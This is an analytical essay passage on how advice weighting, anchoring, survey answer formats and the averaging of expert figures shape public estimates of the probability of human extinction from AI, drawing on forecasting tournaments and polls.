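People give more weight to advice from those they think know more. Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 0.48 when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested good advice, for instance by calling the adviser an expert. The average was 0.37 for neutral descriptions and 0.32 for descriptions that suggested poor advice. Adjusting for studies that may be missing lowers these figures to 0.41, 0.36 and 0.29. A weight of 0.48 is close to equal weighting, which *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, considers right only for an adviser exactly as reliable as the listener. The chapter therefore counts even an equal split as too little when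 the adviser is an expert whose estimates are more accurate on average.

The kind of question also affects how far people move toward an adviser's estimate. When participants knew nothing in particular about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way on questions with one correct answer but 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts of share prices. Extinction risk surely belongs with the uncertain questions. But Bailey and colleagues found no such difference when participants believed the adviser was good, so it would be a mistake to add the effect of uncertainty to the effect of a good adviser and predict a weight well above one half for a famous scientist.

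These averages come from situations unlike a public hearing, where people may see an eminent scientist look worried. The usual questions concern calories in food, dates of historical events or distances between cities, according to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, and an experimenter can look up the answers. In 111 of the 129 samples, participants dealt with the adviser through a computer.

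An average can also hide how individuals respond. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies, separating people who kept their first answer, people who adopted the adviser's and people who compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall and few people adopted the advice outright, but in some studies more people kept their first answer than compromised. If 100 people in an assembly all started at 1% and heard an expert say 20%, an average weight of 0.39 on the expert's figure could mean that everyone moved to about 8%. It could also mean that 39 people moved to 20% and 61 stayed at 1%, which would make agreement much harder.

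### The same shift on two scales

A participant thinks that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, hears an expert say 20%, and afterwards says 7%. The weight of advice is

(7 − 1) / (20 − 1) = 6 / 19 ≈ 0.32.

By the benchmark of one half, the participant has given the expert too little weight. Measured by ratios, however, the participant has moved more than halfway to the expert's figure, because the new estimate is seven times the old one and the expert's figure is less than three times the new one.

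The *log-odds* scale is one way to take ratios into account. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 at 50% and falls without limit as p approaches zero. This spreads out small probabilities, so that the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 9%. The three probabilities in the example become:

| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
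| First estimate | 1% | −4.60 |
| Expert's figure | 20% | −1.39 |
| Final estimate | 7% | −2.59 |

The weight of advice is now

(−2.59 + 4.60) / (−1.39 + 4.60) ≈ 0.63.

Suppose a participant starts at 1%, an expert says 20%, and the benchmark is to move halfway toward the expert. The halfway point is 10.5% in probabilities but about 4.8% in log-odds, so any final answer between those two values gives the expert too little weight when measured in probabilities and too much when measured in log-odds.

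The direction of the change also matters. A second participant who starts at 20%, hears an expert say 1% and also ends at 7% has a weight of 0.68 in probabilities and 0.37 in log-odds. If a researcher compared the two participants in probabilities, the reassuring expert would seem twice as persuasive as the alarming one, but in log-odds the alarming expert would seem more persuasive by nearly as much.

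Estimates of distances between cities rarely have this problem, because few of them are wrong by a factor of twenty. The average of 0.39 doesn't simply carry over to extinction probabilities, because the result depends on the scale. For the first participant, it predicts a final answer of 8.4% when applied to probabilities but 3.4% when applied to log-odds.

One argument for preferring log-odds is that they simplify Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. The rule multiplies the odds by a number that represents the strength of the evidence, which is equivalent to adding log-odds. Going from 1% to 7% multiplies the odds by about 7.5, so the first participant has treated the expert's statement as about 7.5 times more likely to be heard if AI will cause extinction than if it will not. We can then ask whether the statement is evidence of that strength,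 without using one half as a benchmark. If this expert would have said 20% in either case, the statement is no evidence at all. But participants don't calculate like this, and they may not think in log-odds. A researcher who reports a weight of advice for extinction risk should give it on both scales.

### Signs of anchoring

We cannot tell from the size of a shift whether someone learned or was anchored, so researchers have to vary something that would matter to a learner, or something that would not, and see whether the estimates change. For example, they can tell participants that a figure is random. A learner would ignore it, so any movement towards it is anchoring.

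Experiments on advice have come close to separating anchoring from learning. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, ran four experiments in which they told participants that the advice was useless. According to *Context of advice*, the advisory estimates came from a random number generator, so they deserved no weight. Participants still moved towards them. Some may have done so on purpose, perhaps thinking that the number could be a hint, but the movement remained after the experimenters controlled for intentional use of the advice.

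Politeness is another possible reason for giving weight to bad advice. Treffenstädt describes a suggestion by Harvey and Fischer that people take a token amount of advice to avoid offending the adviser, who might otherwise stop helping. Soll and Larrick suspected that a social norm led people to follow poor advice from a respected expert. Neither idea explains very well why people move their estimates towards the output of a random number generator, which cannot be offended. Both could easily matter in an assembly, where the expert is in the room and has given up time to attend. Anonymous questionnaires would help to separate politeness from belief.

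Another way to tell them apart is to keep the number the same and change its source. A learner should move further towards a good source than towards a poor one, while equal movement would suggest anchoring on the number. On this test, people behave partly like learners. The difference between 0.48 and 0.32 in the meta-analysis shows that a source's reputation affects how far they move. The 0.32 is not in itself a sign of anchoring, because the advisers in that category included novices. A novice's estimate of a distance has some value, and may be as useful to another novice as their own.

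Anchoring is easier to tell from learning when the advice is useless. Schultze (2010), in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, a German dissertation on the overuse of worthless advice, found that participants relied heavily on supposedly competent advisers but could not fully discount useless advice. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. Across four experiments, participants gave the arbitrary numbers less weight than the advice, but those numbers still shifted their judgments.

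Hütter and Fiedler's experiments also suggest a way for people to recognise when they are learning from advice rather than being anchored. How far participants moved towards advice was related to how confident they felt, whereas movement towards arbitrary anchors was not. Participants apparently did not regard the arbitrary numbers as informative, even while moving towards them. It mattered whether the advice concerned the item they were estimating, but not whether it supposedly came from a human being or a computer. Assembly members may therefore give less weight to a speaker's 10% that refers to an AI takeover and not to extinction, but only if somebody points out the difference.

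These results fit a picture in which a quoted figure has two effects. One grows with the credibility of the source, and the other does not. Schultze and colleagues found that the anchoring part of the movement was independent of the quality of the advice. If the same is true of extinction risk, an experiment with three groups could estimate both parts. One group would see no number, another would see 20% with a clear statement that a computer had picked it at random, and the last would see 20% from a named expert. If the median answers were, say, 4%, 5% and 9%, about one percentage point of the expert's effect would be anchoring and four would be a response to the source. (This assumes that the two parts simply add up, which may be wrong, and that participants believe the statement about the computer.)

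People who are swayed by a forecast's source are not always learning from expertise. They may trust a speaker for a confident manner or a famous employer, neither of which makes a forecast more accurate. Experiments that vary credibility show that people respond to reputation, and an unearned reputation can mislead them just as a random number can.

The order in which people hear experts provides a further test. Suppose everyone in two groups starts at 1% and hears the same two experts, but in opposite orders. One expert's evidence should multiply the odds by 8 and the other's should halve them. Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so someone learning from the evidence ends at odds of 4 to 99, or 3.9%, whoever speaks first. If the groups finish with different estimates, the order must have influenced them, because both heard the same information. However, participants may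 assume the organisers put the best expert first. Telling both groups that the order was drawn at random would prevent this.

Anchoring and advice-taking may also differ in how consistent each person is across questions. In *Assimilation to External Cues*, Rebholz, Röseler and Groß reanalysed three published experiments with 344 participants. Susceptibility to anchors was again inconsistent from one question to the next, but people who gave a lot of weight to advice on one question tended to do so on others. Differences between the experiments could not fully explain this contrast, and the team planned a further study under uniform conditions. If the contrast holds, taking advice is partly a personal habit or policy, while anchoring depends less on the person and can happen to anyone.

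### Whether an extinction probability deserves any weight

This leaves open how far a reasonable listener should move toward an expert's estimate. Experimenters can measure an adviser's accuracy on distances or calorie counts, but not on AI extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They write that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves". Someone who announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years would have to produce evidence, since the number itself is not evidence.

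They see three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these helps much in estimating whether people will build AI systems more capable than themselves or lose control of them. The second is to calculate from a trusted model. This works for asteroids because physicists know how the frequency of impacts falls with their size, and can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones nobody has seen. No comparable theory exists for technology and politics.

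That leaves a forecaster's own judgement, backed by a record of being right. The essay argues mathematically that such a record is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. Suppose that one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another does too but never gives an answer below 1%. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 1% minimum affects only about one event in a hundred, and changes the score very little even there, so luck on the other events hides the difference. To be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead would take something like a hundred million forecasts under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule. A person who calls elections well could therefore overestimate rare disasters a thousandfold without anyone finding out.

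Exaggerated fears of rare events are detectable in principle, given enough suitable questions. If two forecasters answer the same 300 questions about unrelated rare events, and one says 1% each time while the other says one in a million, their records will soon differ. If the first is right, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The larger problem is that a good record on floods or bank failures would be little evidence of skill at forecasting human extinction, for which no one can build a track record.

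The spread of opinion is further evidence that the experts' figures may be unreliable. In the persuasion tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the tournament's graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found much the same speculation anyone might offer. They also suspect that the figures are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to work on its safety or take up forecasting.

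Now that the tournament's medians are public, future forecasters may anchor on them and adjust only a little, so the range of estimates could narrow without anyone learning anything. Agreement among experts would then be weaker evidence than it looks.

In 2026, when probabilities of doom were back in the news, Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay and wrote in a new preface that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They do not object to forecasting as such. Narayanan advises an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about AI, and the essay recommends forecasting nearer and better-defined events, such as effects on employment.

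Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against deferring to experts, but it does not follow that listeners should keep their first estimates. If an expert's hunch is only as credible as the listener's own, and their errors are independent, the best estimate is the average of the two, which gives the expert's figure a weight of one half. To justify ignoring the expert, one would have to show that the listener's first estimate is better or that the expert's is biased in a known direction. Narayanan and Kapoor do offer reasons to expect an upward bias, but they leave possible causes of underestimation out of their essay because, they argue, the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

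A reader who commented on the essay made a related complaint. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader argued, it is odd for Narayanan and Kapoor to be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, but asked why the policies should not also have to do good if the risk were high.

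Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the persuasion tournament, defends the numbers on other grounds. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he says that people who debate these risks already rely on forecasts but leave them unstated. A legislator who holds a hearing on extinction, for example, has assumed that the risk is big enough to matter. Published probabilities give people a starting point, so they can say "I am much less worried than this" and explain why. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, adds that "AI risk is high" might mean 2%, which is high given the stakes, or 40%, or 80%. The word "possible" is even vaguer, since Yampolskiy and LeCun could both use it.

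Numbers can be misunderstood too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. The figure exposed the misunderstanding, since nobody would have guessed from the word "optimist" alone that she saw a one in seven chance of disaster. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, who take the episode as a sign that numbers fail even as signals, because experts turn vague fears into percentages and policymakers turn the percentages back into vague fears.

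A follow-up to the tournament gives a better example of what people can learn from numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups, one worried about AI and the other sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, the sceptics put it at 0.1%, and long discussion hardly brought them closer. But when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes, including the death of half of humanity, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing, which they might never have discovered if they had described themselves only as "worried" and "not worried".

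The figures may still be inaccurate. Karger says that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. He also thinks that policymakers have trouble using a number from a "black box" and find it easier to rely on an analyst who explains the mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want forecasters to publish their evidence and method. They praise the tournament for doing so, and advise policymakers to ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' answers. An assembly member who hears only a number can only decide how far to trust the expert, but one who also hears the expert's reasons can ask which facts would have led the expert to say 2% instead of 20%.

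## How answer formats and quoted figures move public estimates of AI extinction

To measure how an expert's figure affects an assembly, organisers would need to know what its members believed beforehand. Public surveys produce very different estimates of extinction risk, and these depend heavily on the *answer format*, the way respondents give their estimate. They may type a percentage, drag a slider, choose among ranges or complete the phrase "1 in X". In one pair of surveys, changing the format and adding a list of examples lowered the public's median estimate by a factor of several hundred thousand. The anchors in the wheel of fortune and Tucson house experiments had far smaller effects.

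### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

Alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for experts and practised forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Neither figure includes disempowerment. The tournament counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*. The graduates' 2% fell between the forecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, so they seemed to view the danger much as the experts did.

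The institute then went back to the same group with a different form of the question. It first showed them ten *reference examples*, known probabilities that help people to place an estimate. Among them were a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1 in X chance". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The percentages had been higher by these factors:

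any cause: 0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

AI: 0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000.

The estimate for AI fell by about two percentage points, from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is a drop of about 600,000-fold. Yampolskiy's 99.9% is only about 10,000 times as high as LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%. The drop matters to anyone who weighs policies by expected harm. With a world population of eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction comes to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance comes to about 270.

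In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger told Luisa Rodriguez that this result should give pause to people who rely on the specialists' numbers, because the public had given much the same percentages before its estimates collapsed. When he spoke, in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second form of the question on experts or forecasters. There is reason to expect a smaller shift in those groups, since many of the experts had settled views on AI before they were asked, and practised forecasters are more used to odds than most graduates. But even if the experts' estimate fell by a factor only one thousandth as large as the public's, it would go from 3% to 1 in 20,000. In that case, the figures that an assembly hears from experts would be as high as they are partly because experts are usually asked for percentages.

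### Why the estimates fell

The follow-up differed from the original survey in its answer format and reference examples. Participants were also answering for the second time, and they may have taken the repeated question and the helpful examples as a hint that their first answer was wrong. No comparison group received the second questionnaire in percentages or without examples, so we cannot tell how much of the drop came from each change.

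Percentages seem to discourage very small answers. In July 2018, an online survey asked 395 Americans to type the percentage chance of human extinction, from any cause, within 50 years. Of these, 34% answered zero, 19% answered 1%, and only 5% gave a number in between. Unless they think to use decimals, people who consider extinction possible but extremely unlikely have to choose between 0%, which denies the possibility, and 1%, which is far higher than they mean. The "1 in X" format allows much smaller answers without decimals, and people mostly see it used for rare events such as lottery wins.

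This can't be the full explanation. In the tournament's public survey, which also used percentages for this question, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%. Many respondents may have answered zero, in which case the median only reflects the smallest nonzero answers, but some people evidently do use decimals when the risk seems remote enough.

The reference examples may also have influenced the answers. One of them, a newborn's chance of becoming president, is 1 in 10 million, close to both of the follow-up's medians. Karger himself raised the objection that people who see a set of tiny numbers will give a tiny number. When the institute later repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. He thinks they may have had little sense of what these numbers mean, or may have been trying to say "very low" with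 whatever the list offered. If they only meant "very low", 1 in 30 million is no more a settled belief than 2% was, and the same people might have answered 1 in 1,000 if the list had stopped there.

The case for showing examples is that they are true and most people need them. Someone who answers 2% implies that AI extinction is 6,000 times as likely as dying from lightning and 200,000 times as likely as a given baby growing up to be president. Few of the graduates can have meant that, and the examples let them notice what their answers imply.

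Karger showed how a quoted figure can change an estimate by asking Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed that it was lower than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she revised her answer to 1 in 70,000, reasoning that stings probably kill more people than lightning does. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000, so her error shrank from a factor of 20 or more to a factor of 1.4. If the lightning figure had worked purely as an anchor, her new estimate should have stopped short of it rather than gone past it. One guess by a well-informed interviewer proves little, though, and Karger said that he did not know whether examples improve people's answers on average.

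Unlike deaths from bee stings, human extinction also has no historical records. A respondent can reason that stings must kill more people than lightning, but would struggle to say whether AI is more or less likely to end humanity than a baby is to become president. Karger suggests working up to the hard cases, for instance by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, when present records will be a weaker guide.

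An experiment could separate the format from the examples by assigning people at random to all four combinations. The institute has tried only two of them:

| | No examples | Ten reference examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | Median of 2% for AI | Not tested |
| **"1 in X"** | Not tested | Median of 1 in 30 million for AI |

Suppose the median was 0.001% among people who answered in percentages after seeing the examples, and 1 in 5,000 among people who completed "1 in X" without examples. These medians are 2,000 and 100 times lower than 2%. If the two effects multiplied, people who got both changes would have a median of 1 in 10 million. A median of 1 in 30 million would mean that each change made the other's effect about three times as large. Each person would answer only once, so repetition could not affect the comparison.

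The experiment should also vary the examples. Some participants could see only everyday events, such as rolling a five with a fair die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident over a lifetime (about 1 in 100). If their median estimate for AI extinction returned to a few per cent, then the choice of examples caused most of the change in estimates.

The institute has taken up part of this problem. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, set out its plans for studying very small probabilities. People usually treat such a probability as zero, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it, so a survey question about extinction may raise people's estimates merely by drawing attention to the subject. The institute wanted to find out whether skilled forecasters can judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they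 judge them accurately in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the right answer. It was also testing comparisons, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike. (A reader suggested going in steps, with people first choosing between, say, "1 in 10 to 1 in 100" and "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000", although those ranges are also numbers that could influence the answer.)

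By the time of Karger's interview, his colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment comparing ways of asking people to forecast unlikely events. Some had produced more accurate forecasts than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part by then, and Karger did not know whether the pattern would last. If it did, organisers would know which format people handle best when the right answer is known. That would be a reason to use the same format for questions about extinction, though it would not prove that the answers were right.

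### Lists of options, free percentages and words

The tournament's survey is an extreme case, but public estimates vary widely in other surveys too. In 2017 the mathematician and entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. He asked about human extinction from any cause within 50 years and offered eighteen possible answers, six of them below 1%. The medians ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, a hundred-thousandfold difference, though both extremes came from samples of more than 200 people who had read identical wording.

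Samples with similar opinions can produce a swing that large. Suppose 99 of 200 people choose 0.00001% or less and the other 101 choose 1% or more. The median is then at least 1%. If three of the 101 had picked the lowest option instead, the median would have been 0.00001% or less, while the mean would hardly have changed. Greenberg's means, which ranged from 11% to 18%, varied much less than his medians.

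The same thing may have inflated the factor of 600,000 in the tournament's survey. If one in five of the graduates had still answered "1 in 10" in the follow-up, the mean would have been at least 2%, however small the other answers were. An organiser who publishes only the median of such a survey could report a steep fall in concern even though a sizeable minority was as worried as before.

A list of options also gives people an idea of what others answer. One multiple-choice survey about AI catastrophe had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, so respondents could reasonably have inferred that low answers were normal and high ones eccentric. Other lists lean towards higher answers. Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries in 2013. Their lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and they labelled 2 in 10 a "slight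 possibility". In response, 24% of people put the chance of human extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared with 13% of the 395 Americans who typed a percentage in 2018. The surveys were five years apart and drew on different populations, so the options are only one possible explanation for the difference. The audience at the Harvard event also chose from ranges.

Wording mattered less in the 2018 survey. Half of the questionnaires referred to humans "going extinct" and half to humans being "wiped out", but the answers did not differ significantly. Respondents were also surprisingly confident in their 50-year estimates. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median confidence was 80, and the most common rating was 100. Yet 49 volunteered that they rarely or never think about human extinction. Such confidence is poor evidence that people would give similar estimates if the answer format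 changed.

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 American adults online and weighted the answers to represent the country. It asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The answers were much higher than those in the tournament's survey, which asked about the same event.

| Survey | Event | Answer format | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
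| Tournament's public survey | AI extinction by 2100 | Percentage | 2% | – |
| Tournament's follow-up | AI extinction by 2100 | "1 in X", with ten examples | 1 in 30 million | – |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | AI extinction by 2100 | Percentage | 15% | 26% |
| Greenberg, 2017 | Extinction from any cause within 50 years | Eighteen options, six below 1% | 0.00001% to 1% | 11% to 18% |
| Online survey, 2018 | Extinction from any cause within 50 years | Percentage | 1% | 8% |

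Both groups answered in percentages, so a switch between percentages and odds can't explain the difference between 2% and 15%. Rethink Priorities surveyed adults of all kinds, not just graduates. It also ran its poll just after prominent AI researchers and executives had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the poll asked people for their opinions of that statement. The statement gave no probability, but anyone who read it before giving an estimate had just learned that prominent people took the danger seriously. The tournament's respondents also estimated the risk of extinction from all causes together, and someone who has settled on 5% for that total can't consistently give AI more than 5%.

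The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities poll was about 1%, and 13% of respondents said there was no chance. The median was much higher because many people gave much larger numbers. Both "Americans see a 15% chance of extinction from AI" and "the typical American answer is 1%" would be fair summaries of the data. Rethink Priorities warns that people who give a probability may not grasp what it implies, and expects answers to be very sensitive to the question and the response options.

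Other answers in the poll suggest the same. About 68% of adults said they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life. That is hard to reconcile with believing there is a 15% chance that AI will kill everyone, though people can ignore distant dangers. On the other hand, 59% agreed with the statement that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and someone who thought the chance was 1 in 30 million would have little reason to agree. Most people's belief probably lies between those two numbers, and it may be too vague to express as a number.

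An organiser could offer answers in words instead of numbers. Rethink Priorities did this in an earlier survey, in April 2023, and 66% of people called extinction from AI "not at all likely" within ten years, while 46% said the same for the next 50 years. Comparing the 66% with the later median of 15% would exaggerate the effect of words, because the later question ran to 2100. Still, 46% is far more than the 13% who answered zero in June, so many people who say "not at all likely" would probably give a number above zero if asked for one. In a YouGov poll the same year, which set no time limit, 44% thought it "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would end the human race. Verbal answers avoid the influence of a printed number, but the results still depend on the deadline and the words offered.

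### Eleven arguments, one with an expert figure

None of these surveys shows what happens when people hear an expert's number. AI Impacts, which polls AI researchers, came closer in 2024 with what it calls a "small and scrappy poll" of the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. The question set no deadline. Participants then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

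In a poll on AI extinction risk that Nathan Young ran with AI Impacts, people typed their estimate, used a slider or pressed a button for a range. Across all three formats, the starting estimates had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%, but people with buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Young suspects that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. To calculate how much people changed their estimates, AI Impacts replaced each range with a single number, roughly the geometric mean of its ends (the square root of their product). For the 5–25% button, that number is 11.2%. If AI Impacts handled the starting estimates in the same way, the 11% median may mostly reflect the value assigned to that button.

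The format also affected how often people changed their answers. People using a slider moved more in both directions, presumably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, so a researcher could mistake imprecise placement for a change of opinion. People using buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed, which surprised AI Impacts. Buttons should hide some changes, since a person can go from 6% to 24% without leaving the 5–25% range. Perhaps people who type also think in wide steps, and either stay at 10% or jump to 20%.

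In the main round, 20% of participants (about 100 people) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. If those who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The average rise was around 1.3 percentage points. These results are weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone, and the results for a "control" argument weaken it further. AI Impacts introduced the control like the others, as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to the production of music. It raised estimates more than two of the genuine arguments did, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

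Counterarguments produced a much clearer shift. In the first round, AI Impacts listed some under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. A split at least this lopsided would arise by chance only about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. It did not assign the counterarguments at random within a round, so something else about the first 40 participants could be responsible, but the reversal shows a potential problem with measuring the effect of a quoted figure. If two briefings differ in both the figure and the number of objections they list, the objections may account for most of the difference in estimates.

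The appeal to expert opinion did worst of the eleven arguments at raising estimates. AI Impacts found this interesting because people who worry about AI constantly use that argument in public. A commenter on AI Impacts' post pointed out that the argument included a figure for experts' "substantial credence (e.g. 5%) on human extinction". The commenter guessed that people first state a higher probability than they believe, and then shift it towards the experts' figure. If that is right, the 5% figure would have lowered most participants' estimates, since the starting median was 11%, even though AI Impacts had chosen the figure to sound alarming.

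The explanation is plausible, and it predicts a large effect. If people moved 39% of the way to the experts' figure, the average in studies of advice, a group that started with a mean of 24% would fall by

0.39 × (24 − 5) ≈ 7.4 percentage points.

Since the other arguments hardly moved the average, a fall of that size should stand out even in a small group. But AI Impacts gives only the argument's rank, and an argument can easily rank low by chance. With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one. At the overall rates, nine of them would raise their estimate and seven would lower it. Even if every argument were equally persuasive, the difference between those two numbers would vary with a standard deviation of about four people. The argument with the worst result would then typically have about four more people lower their estimate than raise it.

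If the ranking were random, this argument would have had a 1 in 11 chance of coming last. The result is mild evidence for the commenter's explanation, but the commenter thought of it after seeing the result. Single answers can also shift the averages noticeably. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. A change like that lowers the mean of a group of 45 by almost 0.6 percentage points, nearly half the average effect in the main round.

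AI Impacts published the individual answers, so anyone could run a better test of the commenter's idea. If people were drawn towards the 5% figure, those who started above it should have lowered their answers and those who started below it should have raised them. An argument that was merely unconvincing would not produce this pattern. The analyst would need to compare the result with the other ten arguments, because people whose first answer was unusually high by chance tend to give a lower one the second time, whatever they read in between. The buttons would help little, since 5% is the boundary between two of them. With only about 45 people, perhaps a third of whom changed their answer, the test might well be inconclusive.

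Even a clear pattern could reflect learning rather than anchoring. Either way, a campaigner or briefing writer who quotes 5% to people who have 11% or 24% in mind would be more likely to reassure them than to alarm them.

### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

Researchers could test the effect of a quoted figure directly by giving randomly chosen groups the same text about AI with a different expert figure in each, perhaps 0.4%, 5% and 15%, or with no figure, and then asking everyone for their own estimate of extinction by a stated date. No such experiment seems to have appeared as a preprint since mid-2024, though a psychology journal could have published one without a preprint. Plous varied the number, but he asked about nuclear war and did not attribute the number to anyone. AI Impacts gave people an expert figure about AI, but only one. Together, these studies make it likely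 that a quoted extinction probability would draw public estimates towards it, but they do not show how far.

The answer format would complicate even this experiment. Suppose participants type a percentage, and one group has just read that experts put the risk at "about 0.4%". That figure conveys expert opinion, but it also shows participants that they can answer with a number below 1%, much as the "less than 1%" button may have done in the AI Impacts poll. People who would otherwise have rounded a much lower estimate up to 1% can now write 0.1%. The group's median would fall, and the researchers would attribute the drop to the experts' opinion, even though a note saying "you may use decimals" could have had the same effect. Giving every group that note would remove most of the problem.

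Asking people to choose a range would cause another problem, because it could hide large changes in their estimates and exaggerate small ones. With the buttons from the AI Impacts poll, a person who went from 4% to 6% after reading "15%" would count as having moved because they crossed a boundary between ranges, but a person who went from 6% to 20% would not because they stayed within one.

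## Choosing and ordering several experts' figures

A briefing for a real assembly would probably quote several experts, since quoting only one would look biased. The organiser then has to decide whose figures to include, how to order them, and whether to add a summary such as an average. Each decision can change what members conclude, even if every figure is accurate.

### One panel, three averages

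Suppose an organiser has invited five experts, who put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 95%. Real experts have published figures across this whole range. The organiser wants to sum up the panel in one number, and there are three common ways to calculate it.

The *median* is the middle figure when the five stand in order of size, which is 10%. (With an even number of experts, it lies halfway between the two in the middle.) The *mean* is the total divided by the number of experts:

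(0.4 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 95) / 5 ≈ 26.1%.

The *geometric mean of odds* takes more steps. The organiser turns each probability p into odds, p/(1−p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability:

0.0040 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 0.25 × 19 ≈ 0.000112

fifth root ≈ 0.162

0.162 / 1.162 ≈ 13.9%.

Averaging the experts' log-odds gives the same answer. An organiser could therefore truthfully write that the panel's average was 10%, 14% or 26%. The choice of guests matters even more:

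| Panel | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 10% | 26.1% | 13.9% |
| Without the expert who said 95% | 7.5% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Without the expert who said 0.4% | 15% | 32.5% | 29.0% |

If the expert who said 95% declines the invitation, the mean falls by 17 percentage points, the geometric mean by 9 and the median by 2.5. The mean falls furthest because each of the five experts contributes a fifth of their figure to it, so the expert who said 95% supplies 19 of its 26.1 points. The other four all gave figures below the mean. An expert at the low extreme affects the mean much less, because no figure can be below zero. Without the expert who said 0.4%, the mean rises by a quarter, while the geometric mean doubles.

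The geometric mean is also sensitive to how extreme the highest and lowest figures are. Replacing 95% with Yampolskiy's 99.9% raises the mean by one point but nearly doubles the geometric mean, to 26.4%. Replacing 0.4% with 0.01%, the top of LeCun's range, hardly changes the mean but lowers the geometric mean to 7.2%. If one expert answered exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others had said. The median would stay at 10% in all these cases, but it would also stay there if the two highest figures were 11% and 12%, so it doesn't show how worried the most worried experts are.

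People who combine forecasts disagree about which average to use. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If one of the two has taken everything into account, the other adds nothing, and the listener cannot tell which is which, the listener should give each figure a 50% chance of being the right one to adopt. The rules of probability then give 5.5%.

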